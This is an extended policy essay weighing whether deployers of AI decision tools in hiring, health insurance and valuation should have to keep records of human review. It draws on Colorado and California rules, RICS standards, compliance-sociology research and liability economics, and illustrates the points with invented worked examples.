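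Colorado adopted its rules on 19 November, according to *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter for recruiters. In the wording it quotes, the presumption covers a score, rank, classification or recommendation about a person that the deployer reviews "before or during the decision-making process". The presumption no longer appears to depend on whether the decision matched the output. A decision that went against the output is now one kind of evidence that can rebut it. This answers the complaint about penalising accuracy, but apparently by broadening the presumption.

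The other evidence a company can offer is that the person who decided independently reviewed or analysed substantial information other than the output, had the time reasonably necessary to do so, and had the authority and expertise. The rules give the example of a hiring manager who reads work samples, interviews each candidate and also looks at the AI's scores. The state still presumes that the scores mattered. A manager who simply hires the top name on a ranked list cannot rebut this, but the manager in the example probably can, "so long as the hiring manager can provide evidence of the review".

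Considering how much time reviewers have is a better test than requiring a signature. A recruiter with two minutes per candidate would struggle to claim an independent review, and rewriting the form would not change that. The company would have to give the recruiter more time or accept that the act applies.

Still, the evidence is meant to show that a person decided independently of the AI, not that anyone checked the AI's output. The hiring manager in the example could satisfy the rule without learning that the system had miscounted a candidate's experience. This does no harm to candidates the manager interviews, but it matters more for those whose low scores kept them from getting an interview.

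Suppose the warehouse company's recruiter reads only the 20 highest-scoring applications and rejects the other 180. Reading those 180 independently at ten minutes each would take 30 hours. The company could instead accept that the act applies, send 180 explanations and wait for requests for review. If 5% of the rejected applicants asked and each review took half an hour, the reviews would take four and a half hours. The figures are invented, but many employers would face a similar choice, and most would probably wait for requests, so the applicant with three years' experience would get a proper check only by asking for one.

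A company that checks every applicant can use its evidence to show that the act does not apply. Its applicants would then lose the right to an explanation and a second review, on the grounds that a person had already considered them properly. This is reasonable if the evidence is true. If a recruiter invents it, applicants get neither the original check nor a second review, and may never learn that they were scored.

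### How closely to prescribe a human review

The rules must also set out what a company has to do when a rejected applicant asks for a human review. Crenshaw argued that the October draft went further than the statute, which according to the Chamber required only a trained reviewer with authority to override the decision. That summary omits the statute's requirements that the reviewer consider primary evidence and not default to the output, which make the review a new assessment rather than a sign-off on the first decision.

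Business groups had a stronger complaint about time and cost. The Chamber said the department had published no quantitative analysis of compliance costs, and asked that the duties not apply until at least 12 months after the final rules. The department had replied to earlier requests by saying that the attorney general would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw pointed out that such a statement does not bind anyone later.

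Consumer groups thought the rules were too weak. EPIC, a privacy organisation, and two other groups said deployers could use parts of the draft to evade their responsibilities. Contestability's *Making review rights usable* summarises a more specific proposal, from a comment by Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student. Thornhill asked for records, made at the time, of what a human decision-maker had actually considered, and for reasons specific to the decision. Applicants who are told that the company counted four months of experience against a requirement of twelve can look for a mistake, which they can't do if they are told only that it considered "employment information".

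Thornhill's proposal would connect the record to the person best placed to spot the error. The warehouse company's applicant would know at once that one year of experience was wrong, while a reviewer looking at a tidy application and a plausible score might miss the error.

Under the adopted rules, a company must confirm a request for human review within 10 days and complete the review within 45, and AI "may not assist" in it. This ban stops a company from having one AI system approve another's work, but it also prevents a reviewer from using AI to search a long file for something they might miss.

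According to Staney, the rules had been adopted but were not yet final as of 3 December 2026. The act is still due to take effect on 1 January 2027, but a court order in xAI's case has put enforcement on hold until two weeks after the judge rules. There is therefore no evidence yet from Colorado on whether companies respond to the presumption by reviewing applications more carefully, writing better notes, or doing neither.

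### California's rules and American bank guidance

California's regulations on automated decisions also apply from 1 January 2027, but they leave out more systems. They cover larger companies and those that handle or sell a lot of personal information, and only where AI replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. The rules don't apply if a person is sufficiently involved. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), that person must understand what the output means and how to use it, consider it alongside other relevant information, and have the power to decide differently as a result.

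A recruiter who compared the low score with the applicant's CV would meet this test, and the company would then have no duties to the applicant under these rules. The test does not require the recruiter to write anything down. A careful company might keep a note in case the regulator asked, but it would have less reason to in California than in Colorado, where the law presumes that a score mattered.

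Where the rules apply, companies must generally let people opt out of the automated decision or appeal to a person who can overturn it, though there are exceptions, including some hiring tools. People can also ask how the system processed their information and how the company used the output. These rights could expose a mistake in an individual case if the person affected uses them.

The Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance on models, SR 11-7, advised banks to have independent experts challenge their models, and to document each model well enough for someone unfamiliar with it to understand how it works and where it fails. This standard is demanding, but it applies to the model rather than to a loan officer's check of one score. Newer guidance, SR 26-2, reportedly excludes generative AI. If so, it does not extend even that documentation to chatbots that bank staff might use to summarise a loan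 application or draft a refusal.

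## The case for the duty

The best arguments for a duty to record checks on AI output come mostly from people who were proposing something slightly different. RICS was writing rules for surveyors. Privacy groups want companies to assess the risks of AI systems before using them, and three Cambridge researchers want records of every stage of a decision, from buying the software to dealing with the consequences. Most of their reasons apply equally well to a health insurer using AI.

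### Writing down reasons forces a decision

When RICS consulted on a draft of its standard in spring 2025, one suggestion was that a clear disclaimer on AI-generated content should be enough. In RICS's *Basis for Conclusions* (2025), the expert group that advised on the draft called disclaimers "wholly inappropriate" and explained that making and documenting a decision about reliability "is about keeping a human in the loop". To another suggestion, that a general awareness of risk replace the risk register, the group answered that a register makes firms consider what to do about each risk, whereas "awareness is only the first step".

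The argument is that a reviewer can click "approve" without forming any opinion of the draft, but one who must write specific reasons has to form an opinion. To do that they have to look at the evidence, where they will find some errors they would otherwise have missed. In the scan claim, a reviewer who has to explain why the patient has not met the physiotherapy requirement will look for evidence of physiotherapy, and the letter is in the file. *Assessing the Assessments* (Tobin-Miyaji, 2025), a report for the privacy organisation EPIC, likewise argues that proper risk assessments of whole systems "force businesses to carefully evaluate" the risks of what they plan to do.

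The best objection is that writing takes time that reviewers need for reading. If the insurer allows six minutes a claim and the note takes one, the reviewer has five left to read the file. Some surveyors similarly complained that paperwork on low-risk systems would divert effort from high-risk ones. RICS replied that its standard covers only AI with a material impact, all of which it considers high risk, and that the documents it requires "are not that extensive". Of the respondents, 61% called the demands achievable. But only 71 people took part, and over a third of those who answered a question about their own use of AI were not yet using it for surveying, which means many were guessing.

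RICS's reply helps the insurer less, because each of its 10,000 monthly drafts has a material impact on somebody. A better reply is that working out a reason is part of checking, so the only extra work is typing it. Experiments on accountability could test whether that is true. This argument would fail if reviewers who had to write reasons caught no more errors than reviewers who only had to click, because it depends on the duty prompting people to check and on their checks finding errors.

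### A named person cannot blame the software

An AI system cannot lose its licence or pay damages. Sawhney, Storey and Bagust, who work for RICS, write that a system's outputs are not advice, because "the system assumes no responsibility or accountability". A person or company has to take responsibility instead, but when several have contributed to a decision, each can blame another. *The responsible use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in real estate valuation* (Sellars, 2026) lists these "liability gaps" among the risks behind the surveyors' standard. The argument for naming a person is that someone who expects to answer for a mistake will take more care. In RICS's words, signing off puts "more of an onus on the signing surveyor to be informed".

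Tobin-Miyaji describes a case in which it could easily be unclear who was responsible. An employer rejected a Deaf Indigenous woman after an automated video interview. Acting on her behalf, the American Civil Liberties Union accused HireVue, which had developed the interview software, and Intuit, which had used it to recruit, of discrimination. Tobin-Miyaji argues that both companies should have assessed the software, and that neither a developer nor a deployer should be able to avoid an assessment by pointing to the other. Tobin-Miyaji also argues that businesses should have to identify the people who contributed to an assessment and approved it, so that they take it seriously.

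A signature is enough to identify who approved AI output, but experience in the courts suggests that it is a weak safeguard. National Law Review's *Attorney Accountability Is the Missing Layer in Legal AI* (2026) proposes little more than a signature for law firms, whose software would record which lawyer approved an AI draft and when. By early 2026, according to Sawhney and colleagues, a public database listed more than 1,300 cases worldwide involving AI hallucinations, typically invented citations and other false material in court documents. Somebody had presumably signed most of those documents. The cases show that plenty of people will sign without checking, although they do not show how many other signatories checked properly.

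Naming a reviewer could also be unfair. If the insurer allows two minutes a claim, the person who signs the scan denial takes the blame for a manager's staffing decision. An account of the steps protects the reviewer better than a signature, because it can show that nobody had time to open the medical notes. A rule can also require firms to name more senior people. Pullinger and Rowlands require firms to set out in their policies the roles, responsibilities and liabilities of everyone involved in buying or using AI. These replies are only partly convincing, since few employees will write "I did not have time to read the file" in a document that their manager can see.

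Naming people works only if regulators and employers act on bad records, and if they penalise whoever decided how much time reviewers would have, not just the most junior person on the file.

### A record made at the time shows what happened

A patient who suspects that the insurer made a mistake needs to know what the reviewer looked at, and so does a regulator. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, borrow their approach from English administrative law, under which courts review the decisions of public bodies. The courts generally ask how a body reached its decision rather than whether the decision was right. They ask, for example, whether it considered all the relevant information, ignored what was irrelevant and got its facts right. Cobbe and colleagues think this method would work for AI-assisted decisions in any sector, though they do not want to hold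 companies to the legal standards for public bodies.

One advantage of this method is that nobody has to understand the inside of the AI model. Someone investigating the scan claim could ask whether the physiotherapy letter was in the file, whether the system received it, and whether the reviewer considered it. But the investigator will get answers only if someone recorded them. Cobbe and colleagues coin the term "unwitting opacity" for cases in which the people running a system "simply don't think to record" what an investigator will later need. A duty to record would address this directly. Cobbe and colleagues add that the record must cover what actually happened, because day-to-day practice tends to differ from the written procedure.

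Without such records, the person harmed has to prove what happened. EPIC, CFA and Fairplay (2026), three American non-profit groups that campaign on privacy, consumer rights and children's interests, told Colorado's regulators that vague disclosures leave consumers to prove both that a company used an automated system on them and how it affected the decision. In a comment on the Colorado rules, summarised by Contestability, Kerry Thornhill distinguishes the factors that produced a system's output from the organisation's reasons for acting on it. A system log may help identify the factors, but only the organisation can supply its reasons, and it will do so more reliably from a note made on the day of the decision than from memory a year later.

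Cobbe and colleagues acknowledge that too many records could make the truth harder to find. Investigators may have too much material to sift, some organisations will bury the important facts deliberately, and detailed files about vulnerable people can do harm if they leak. Cobbe and colleagues therefore recommend recording selectively, keeping information that is relevant, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible to whoever will probably need it. For the scan claim, three sentences about the letter would be enough.

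Selective recording could also accommodate a request from SIFMA (2026), a trade association for securities firms, which asked Colorado to let existing business records satisfy the state's draft rule on documenting human reviews. A second document would add nothing if a firm's ordinary case notes already explain how someone checked the output, but notes that contain only the outcome would not help the patient.

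RICS itself puts little weight on this argument. When asked what surveyors should do with their records of material AI use, its expert group said that record keeping was a tool for consistency and responsible use, "rather than for auditing purposes". For an investigator, auditing matters more, so the records have to be true. The patient also needs someone to read them. If comparisons with system logs regularly showed that reviewers had described checks they never made, the records would mislead investigators, which is worse than having no records.

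### Many records together can reveal a faulty system

AI systems tend to repeat their mistakes, but the people who check the output may each see only a few examples. Suppose the insurer's software overlooks 18 physiotherapy letters a month, and six reviewers each find three and correct the claims. If they all record why they made each correction, a manager can count 18 errors and have someone fix the software. The fix also protects patients whose letters a reviewer would have missed.

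Outsiders can rarely find such faults. Tobin-Miyaji gives the example of a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, made by the health software company Epic (unrelated to EPIC). In a study of 27,000 patients, the tool missed 67% of those who developed sepsis. *Transparency and Accountability in AI-Driven Decisions* (Scherer, 2024), a presentation to a Colorado task force by the digital-rights group Center for Democracy & Technology, calls the kind of access these researchers had "a rarity". A hospital could look for the same fault in its own records, but records of how doctors checked the tool's warnings would not be enough, because the tool gave no warning for the patients it missed. Somebody would also have to check a sample of the patients who got no warning.

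Supporters also hope that a duty to question suppliers will make them more open. Surveyors told RICS that some manufacturers would not share information about their systems, but RICS kept its compulsory questions anyway. It thought suppliers were unlikely to answer the one about environmental impact at present, but kept it because it expected better information in time. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, advises organisations to improve how they gather information from developers and vendors. A supplier that can ignore one surveyor may find it worth preparing an answer if every customer has to ask the same question in writing.

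A legislature could get those answers faster by ordering developers to provide them. The Colorado General Assembly's 2026 act requires developers to give deployers documentation on a system's intended uses, the categories of its training data, its known limitations, and how to use it and have people review its output. The draft rules of August 2026 would also have required a company that built a product on someone else's system to obtain the original developer's documentation and pass it on, according to the legal blog Byte Back (2026).

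This objection is largely right about supplier disclosure, and compulsory questions look like a second-best measure for places without such a law. But it does not weaken the argument about patterns of error. As Tobin-Miyaji points out, the risks of a particular use can differ from those the developer foresaw, and training data that suits one population may not suit another. The developer may never have seen the kind of letter that local physiotherapists write. The insurer's records would show the problem if someone read them together. There would be little reason to require a record for every output if organisations never compared the records, or if they could learn just as much from an occasional sample.

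### Most errors may never produce a complaint

A patient who believes the denial letter does not appeal, and may never learn that the insurer had the physiotherapy letter all along. Scherer argues that outsiders usually cannot tell whether a company is using an automated system unless the company tells them, and cites the American insurer Cigna's "secret automated rejection of insurance claims". A company can also decide for itself that a disclosure law does not cover its system, and outsiders cannot challenge that decision if they do not know the system exists.

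Suppose that 150 of the insurer's 200 wrong drafts would leave the claimant worse off and the other 50 would pay too much. If one in ten of those 150 claimants appealed and won, the insurer would correct 15 decisions. The other 135 people would go without money or treatment that the policy covers. Reviewers who checked every draft and caught only half the errors would stop 75 of the 150 before the letters went out.

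Complaints would also mislead the insurer about how often its software makes mistakes. From fifteen successful appeals in 10,000 claims, it might infer an error rate of 0.15%, when the true rate of errors against claimants is 1.5%. A random sample of 200 drafts would contain only three such errors on average, fewer than the appeals reveal, but it would give a fairer, though rough, estimate of the rate.

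Even those who do complain may get their answer too late. EPIC, CFA and Fairplay raised this objection to Colorado's 60-day period for companies to fix a breach. By the time a company admits it wrongly rejected someone for a job or a flat, it has probably given it to someone else. Tobin-Miyaji compares AI systems with new medicines, which American law requires companies to test before selling.

Requiring records helps a regulator find skipped checks even when nobody has noticed the harm. A sceptic could object that the argument so far supports only a duty to check, which a legislature can impose without requiring records, as Arizona already does for medical denials. But if a medical director approves denials without reading them and the patients never complain, the regulator has no particular reason to look at that insurer, and little to inspect if it does. An inspector can ask for required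 records at random, without waiting for a victim to come forward.

The argument still depends on how good the reviewers are and on inspectors asking for the records. In the example, reviewers need to catch more than one in ten wrong denials to do better than appeals. If studies found that people checking AI output caught a smaller share of errors than that, the insurer's patients would gain more from a letter explaining exactly why their claim failed and how to appeal.

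## The case that it produces paperwork

Sceptics of the duty rely mainly on research into older rules about discrimination, privacy, auditing and workplace safety. In each field, researchers describe organisations that produced the required documents and went on working much as before. Sceptics expect an insurer that has to record 10,000 checks a month to do the same.

### How a rule becomes a form

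The best-known account of the process comes from Lauren Edelman, a Berkeley sociologist who studied employers' responses to American civil rights law. The law banned discrimination but left it unclear what a fair employer had to do. Employers filled the gap with anti-discrimination policies, complaints procedures and equal opportunity offices, often without giving those offices real authority. As more employers adopted these structures, lawyers and judges came to see them as signs that a company obeyed the law. *When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) calls this "legal endogeneity", meaning that the organisations a law regulates shape what judges think it requires.

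Waldman (2020), in *Privacy Law's False Promise*, found something similar in technology companies. A former Google employee remembered a manager saying that "privacy checked the boxes, so we can go ahead". After a settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, an American consumer regulator, Google had to submit regular independent assessments of its privacy programme. The first concluded that Google's controls worked well enough, but cited only Google's own description of them as evidence.

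A duty to record "adequate" checks would let the insurer's compliance department decide what is adequate, and it might settle on a tick box marked "medical notes reviewed". More precise wording might not help. Waldman argues that the privacy rules that are clear focus so heavily on process that software can produce the paper trail they require.

Eleven of 13 privacy compliance professionals Waldman interviewed agreed with a colleague's remark that "we document everything so we have a log when someone comes after us". This is a small group, and a reviewer who keeps records for fear of a lawsuit may still keep very accurate ones.

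Some forms do change the work. *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) cites research by Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly on which employment programmes raised the number of women and minority managers. Diversity training and networking programmes did little, but agreements with a federal regulator that set goals and timetables for hiring or promotion worked, because the employer had to answer for the result. The insurer's equivalent would be a target for the share of seeded errors its reviewers catch.

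Who runs the process inside the firm also matters. In an ethnographic study of safety practices, Silbey and a co-author found that some staff saw the regulator as an ally and others as a threat or an obstacle, depending on their expertise, their authority and how continuous their relationship with the regulator was. The insurer's medical staff, who want to know why the AI overlooks physiotherapy letters, would probably write better questions for the record than lawyers preparing for a lawsuit. Edelman's theory explains how a rule can turn into an empty form, but does not show that every rule will. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), a discussion of Edelman's book *Working Law*, leaves the conditions under which symbolic structures might be effective to future research.

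### When judges accept the form as proof

Empty forms do more damage if they also protect the company in court. Krieger and colleagues examined 1,024 federal court opinions on job discrimination from 1965 to 1999. Trained law students recorded how judges treated 45 types of workplace structure, such as complaints procedures and staff handbooks. They counted a judge as deferring to a structure if the judge used it as evidence that the employer had not discriminated, either without asking whether it worked or despite strong evidence that it did not.

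In *Leopold v. Baccarat*, an employee said her immediate supervisor had harassed her. Under the company's policy, she was to report harassment to that same supervisor, with no promise of protection from retaliation. The court acknowledged these flaws but ruled for the company, saying "any reasonable policy will do". In another case, a hospital defended a dismissal as part of a programme of job cuts. The hospital had dismissed only one person, but the appeal court accepted this defence without asking whether the programme was real.

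On average, judges deferred to a structure 0.40 times per opinion and gave one at least some scrutiny 0.42 times. Employers were much more likely to win outright when judges deferred. The analysis controlled for the judge's politics, the type of claim and the stage of the case, among other things, but not directly for the strength of the evidence. Some judges may have deferred because the employee's case was already weak, so deference may not have caused all of the difference.

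Edelman and colleagues found that deference grew over the period. It was most likely when the employee had little power and when the judge had to rule on something nobody could observe, such as an employer's motives. A patient who sues over the scan would be in much the same position, because they have less power than the insurer and nobody can observe whether the reviewer really considered the letter.

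*Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (Krawiec, 2003) examines several areas of American law in which a company faces a lower penalty, or none, if it can show that it had an "effective" compliance programme. The outward signs of such a programme are easy to copy, and a court can rarely tell afterwards whether it worked. A company that profits from misconduct can therefore buy a cheap imitation and face less punishment. Honest companies also have to spend money on programmes they may not need, because even a well-run firm will have some violations and will want protection. Krawiec accepts that most managers are probably sincere about obeying the law.

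The obvious remedy is to require the record without giving the company any credit for it. The insurer would still have to pay for the scan, however thorough its file looked. That rule would be harder to maintain where liability depends on whether the insurer was careful, since a judge would naturally look at the file. The US Justice Department's new memorandum on companies' records of AI use could also make good-looking files valuable.

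But detailed records can make a judge less deferential. In *McDowell v. Mississippi Power & Light*, an employer said it had refused to promote a woman because of its rule against employing relatives. The court examined how the company had used the rule, found that the company had often ignored it for men whose wives worked there, and ruled for the woman. A written policy would not have revealed this. A diligence record would likewise give a judge more to question than just the fact that a procedure existed.

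### Records made for the inspector

In *The Audit Society*, Power (1997) describes how auditing in Britain and North America has spread since the early 1980s from company accounts to fields such as medicine and teaching. Organisations that expect an audit create systems and reports for an auditor to examine, and staff focus on those instead of the purpose of the work. In *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, Power (2019) tries to explain why this continues despite so many complaints. Power argues that people who repeatedly produce an audit trail come to treat its contents as the facts of their performance, even if they know the trail distorts those facts. They then extend the method to new areas without being required to.

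At the insurer, this might begin with a monthly chart showing that reviewers completed 98% of their records. Managers can easily count completed records, but not wrong denials that nobody noticed. A reviewer who spends 20 minutes finding an obscure letter would lower the team's completion rate, while one who writes quick, tidy notes would raise it.

The best reply, also in Power's 2019 article, is that an audit trail can make something valuable visible enough for an organisation to act on it. One of Power's examples is the cost of patient care, which was only an idea health economists promoted until accounting turned it into something hospitals could use. If the insurer started counting the denials its reviewers corrected, its managers might care about them too.

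*Safety work versus the safety of work* (Rae and Provan, 2019), a paper on workplace safety, distinguishes the safety of work, which is the prevention of injury, from "safety work", which is everything an organisation does mainly to manage safety. Some safety work prevents injuries, but it also helps to convince outsiders that the organisation is doing enough. Because injury prevention is so hard to measure, people rely on evidence of safety work instead.

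In *Should we regulate the safety of work or the work of safety?*, a talk to Australian safety inspectors, Provan and Rae (2020) said that a worker might do a "Take 5", a quick check for hazards before starting a task, to prevent accidents, but the worker writes it down to show somebody later. Provan had seen a 26-page document on how to spray weeds with a non-toxic product. Field staff at another company told Provan, "We will only ever report things that we can't hide."

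Rae explained that regulators inspect paperwork because they can't watch the work. Road crews who maintain water pipes move around so much that their own company has to phone the supervisor to find them, and they may work differently when a visitor arrives. Both speakers accepted that some safety work helps. Rae said it sometimes makes "a big and important difference", but that it is hard to tell when.

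Unlike roadwork, a check on AI output is something an inspector can repeat. An inspector who opens the scan claim a year later will find the same draft and letter. Regulators could therefore inspect the quality of the work directly instead of relying on the reviewer's description. A sceptic would say the inspector then needs only the claim file, not the diligence record. But the file would show only that the denial was wrong. The record might also show whether the reviewer missed the letter or read it and misunderstood the policy, and the insurer would need a different fix for each.

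### The minutes that notes take

Provan (2020) warns in *Safety clutter and what to do about it* that safety procedures and documents can accumulate without making work safer, and can even increase risk by giving workers a negative attitude to safety. Keeping records also takes time. If the invented insurer adds a one-minute note to every six-minute check and hires no more reviewers, they can check only about 8,570 of the month's 10,000 drafts. The 1,430 unchecked drafts would contain about 29 errors.

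Writing the note could still be worthwhile if it made reviewers more careful. Suppose they used to catch half of the errors, or 100 a month. To catch 100 in the smaller number of drafts, they would have to find about 58% of the errors, or about 53% if the note took 20 seconds. If the notes are short, then, the duty only has to improve checking a little to make up for the time they take, but long forms could easily do more harm than good.

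Managers can also make the duty impossible to follow by not allowing enough time for it. Provan and Rae describe a job in a confined space that takes two and a half times as long with fall-protection equipment. If a manager requires the equipment but schedules only enough time to do the job without it, the workers will probably pretend to comply. An insurer that added the note to a two-minute review without allowing more time would create the same problem. A legislature could require deployers to allow enough time, but this would cost deployers more than the form alone.

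### Human review as cover for a bad system

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on how people should oversee algorithms in government. Some restricted decisions made solely by machines, and others asked officials to use their discretion or provide "meaningful" oversight. Green concluded that most research showed people could not reliably do what these policies expected.

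In London, police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they actually were. Other research found that automation bias persisted despite training and explicit instructions to verify the machine's output. Judges often overruled algorithms that recommended releasing defendants, which typically made the decisions worse. Green thinks this is partly because the task is unreasonable. Organisations usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to find its mistakes.

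Green also argues that having a reviewer makes people more willing to accept a bad system. In Detroit, police arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The companies that made the system blamed its operators. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work" and said that the detective and the commanding officer had faced discipline. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the police leadership and the companies more responsible because they chose to use such a system.

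A diligence record could make this worse by giving the chief a signed document to show the press. But if detectives had recorded how each match turned out, the records would have shown that almost all the matches were wrong, which could also have embarrassed the chief. To stop managers from shifting the blame, a rule could require them to add to each record the reviewer's caseload and the time available, so that an overworked reviewer would not have to complain in writing.

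Green's evidence is less discouraging for some kinds of AI output than for others. Much of it concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, which a reviewer cannot settle from any document in the file. But a reviewer can compare the scan denial with the physiotherapy letter. Green also cites an evaluation of a Pennsylvania child-welfare tool, which found that staff overrode many of the tool's errors. Even with the letter in the file, though, a reviewer may check badly because of automation bias.

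Green does not object to written records as such. Green's own proposal would require a government agency to justify its use of an algorithm in writing, with evidence that any human oversight works, and to win public approval before starting. Under a similar rule, the insurer could not let the AI draft denials until it had tested whether its reviewers could catch wrong ones.

### Records that software can write

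Generative AI strengthens the sceptics' case because it can write a plausible diligence record in seconds. A detailed note used to be fairly good evidence of effort, since inventing convincing details took almost as long as reading the file. Now an AI system with access to the file can add a detail like the faint scan of the 2023 deed even if the surveyor hasn't read the file.

Specific notes are weaker evidence of checking if AI makes them easy to invent. Suppose, for illustration, that 70 of every 100 reviewers check properly and write specific notes, and the other 30 do not check. If only three of those 30 invent specific notes, 70 of the 73 specific notes are honest, or 96%. If AI makes inventing them so easy that 27 do it, only 70 of 97 are honest, or 72%. An inspector who reads a specific note then has little more reason to believe that the reviewer checked than before reading it, when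 the chance was 70%.

The insurer might not regard this as cheating. It could buy software that drafts the claim decision and the record together, then ask the reviewer to approve both. In 2020, Waldman described companies selling automated privacy compliance tools, so a market for AI-written diligence records would not be surprising.

The software has to read the evidence to write an accurate note about it, so it may catch a mistake that a lazy reviewer missed. If it reports that the letter shows eight weeks of physiotherapy, the patient may get the scan. But that benefit comes from a second automated check, which the insurer could run without pretending that a person did it. And if the same AI wrote the draft and the note, it might overlook the letter both times.

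A better defence is to ask for evidence that is harder to fake. Reviewers could record their own view before they see the AI's answer, which Green says can improve decisions. System logs could show whether they opened the letter, and deliberately planted errors could show whether they notice mistakes. These measures make the duty more credible, but anyone who proposes them accepts much of the sceptics' point, because the written account would no longer be strong evidence by itself.

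### What would prove the sceptics wrong

A regulator could test whether record-keeping only produces paperwork by randomly assigning claims teams either to record their checks or just to approve or reject each draft. Both groups would have the same number of paid hours and the same errors planted in their drafts. If the teams that kept records caught clearly more errors, and still did so a year later, that would show that record-keeping improves the checking.

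The test would have to include insurers that had not volunteered, since volunteers are the most likely to take the records seriously. It would also have to use the level of inspection the regulator could afford for every deployer. A good result under weekly inspections would give a legislature little evidence about companies that expect an inspector once in ten years.

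## The case for regulating results and rights instead

A legislature could let deployers choose their own checks, which would avoid arguments about what reviewers write. Deployers would pay for the harm that wrong decisions cause, and the people affected would have rights to notice, an explanation and an appeal. Different groups support different parts of this position. The US Chamber of Commerce objects to detailed rules on how people review AI output, and Colorado's legislators replaced duties to manage risk with notices and appeals. Economists who study accident law argue that a firm that pays for the harm it causes has a reason to find the cheapest way to prevent it.

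### Three kinds of regulation

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) classifies rules by the stage of a firm's work they regulate. Technology-based regulation prescribes equipment or steps. Performance-based regulation sets a result and lets the firm decide how to reach it. Management-based regulation requires the firm to study its own risks, plan how to control them, and sometimes document that it followed the plan.

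For the invented health insurer, a technology-based rule might require a reviewer to open the medical notes for every draft denial. A performance-based rule might say that no more than 0.5% of denials may be wrong. Under a management-based rule, the insurer would have to find out where its AI goes wrong, design checks for those places and carry them out.

Prescribed steps work best when firms do similar work with stable technology, because the same steps suit them all. Performance rules work when the government can measure results at a reasonable cost. Coglianese and Lazer see the strongest case for management-based rules where firms vary and results are hard to measure. Food safety is one of their examples. American meat inspectors traditionally checked carcasses by sight and smell, which rarely reveal microbes. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture began requiring meat and poultry plants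 to identify the points in production where they could control a hazard, set a limit for each point, monitor it and keep extensive records.

A duty to record checks on AI output is technology-based regulation if the law lists the checks, and closer to management-based regulation if the deployer designs them. The objection that regulators do not know how best to check AI output applies mainly when the law lists the checks.

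Deployers use AI for such different purposes that a single list would suit few of them. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, argue that AI is too varied and changes too fast for fixed rules. A ban on using race as a variable, for example, may not stop a model from discriminating by postcode. But they think uniform performance tests are equally unrealistic for AI as a whole, and they favour management-based rules with continuing human oversight. Their argument therefore also counts against regulating only results.

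They do accept performance tests for narrow tools, such as AI-assisted brakes, which can take the same test as other brakes. The insurer's claims software is fairly narrow too. A regulator could pick 400 decisions at random and have specialists repeat them, which would take 40 hours at six minutes each. If 2% were wrong, they would find about eight errors, too few to distinguish a 2% error rate from 3% but enough to distinguish it from 10%. The same test would not work for a company whose staff use a chatbot for emails, contracts and sales forecasts, because a single error rate across such different tasks would not mean much.

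### What the insurer would check if it paid for its mistakes

Liability regulates results without requiring anyone to set a target. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005) sets out the standard model. A firm spends *x* on care, the probability of an accident is *p(x)*, and an accident causes harm *h*. More care makes an accident less likely, but each extra dollar helps less than the one before. The best level of care for society minimises *x + p(x)h*, the cost of care plus the expected harm. Under strict liability, the firm pays for the harm however careful it was, so this total is also the firm's own expected cost. It therefore spends more on care until another dollar would prevent less than a dollar of expected harm.

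Suppose each of the insurer's 200 wrong drafts would cost a claimant $1,000 if sent, and the insurer had to pay the full amount. A six-minute check costs $5 and catches half the errors. Suppose the insurer also knows that most errors occur in complicated claims.

| | Routine claims | Complicated claims |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts a month | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Wrong drafts | 40 (0.5%) | 160 (8%) |
| Expected harm that one check prevents | $2.50 | $40 |
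| Cost of one check | $5 | $5 |

The insurer would check the complicated claims but not the routine ones. It would spend $10,000 a month and stop 80 errors. A duty to check everything would stop another 20 errors, saving $20,000, but would cost another $40,000. A regulator would struggle to decide which claims each insurer should check, and the right answer could change with the next software update.

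In the model, the 20 extra errors are acceptable because the claimants receive full compensation. That is reasonable when the harm is an unpaid bill, but much less so when a patient's spine deteriorates while they wait for a scan. Shavell notes that courts are likely to misjudge damages for harms that money cannot repair.

Unlike a duty to check, strict liability also affects how much a firm uses AI. Under the more common negligence rule, a firm that took as much care as a court thinks it should have pays nothing for the accidents that still happen. After the insurer's checks, 80 errors remain in the 2,000 complicated claims, an average of $40 of harm per claim. If AI saves the insurer $30 a claim after the cost of checking, and its staff would make none of those errors without AI, using AI on these claims does more harm than good. An insurer under strict liability would stop using it on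 them, while one that only had to check carefully and record its checks would continue.

But making deployers strictly liable would be a large change. According to Shavell, the law mainly reserves strict liability for especially dangerous activities, such as using explosives.

### When liability fails

Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, compares liability with safety rules on four grounds: who knows more about the risk, what each system costs to run, whether firms can pay for the harm they do, and whether anyone will sue them for it. The first two often favour liability, because firms often know more than regulators and courts only have to act when harm occurs. But liability can fail when a firm can't pay for the harm or nobody sues.

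Victims who do not know about a mistake do not sue. This is also the main argument for making deployers keep records that an inspector can ask for. If only one in ten of the insurer's victims obtained compensation, each wrong decision would cost it $100 on average instead of $1,000. Checking a complicated claim would then save the insurer $4 and cost $5, so it would stop checking and all 200 errors would go uncorrected. A court could multiply damages by ten to make up for this, but only if it knew how many victims had not sued.

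The basic accident model also leaves out the insurer's gain from wrongful denials. If losing an appeal only means paying for the scan, the insurer is hardly worse off than if it had approved the scan initially, and it keeps the money whenever a patient gives up. The $1,000 in the example would therefore have to be added to the benefit the insurer already owed.

Some victims know they lost out but cannot prove that the AI caused the loss. Suppose 40 equally good candidates applied for the warehouse supervisor's job, and the software wrongly gave 20 of them low scores. Even with a correct score, each would have had only a one in 40 chance of the job. If a court asks whether the mistake probably cost a particular applicant the job, it will answer no for all 20, and the company will pay none of them.

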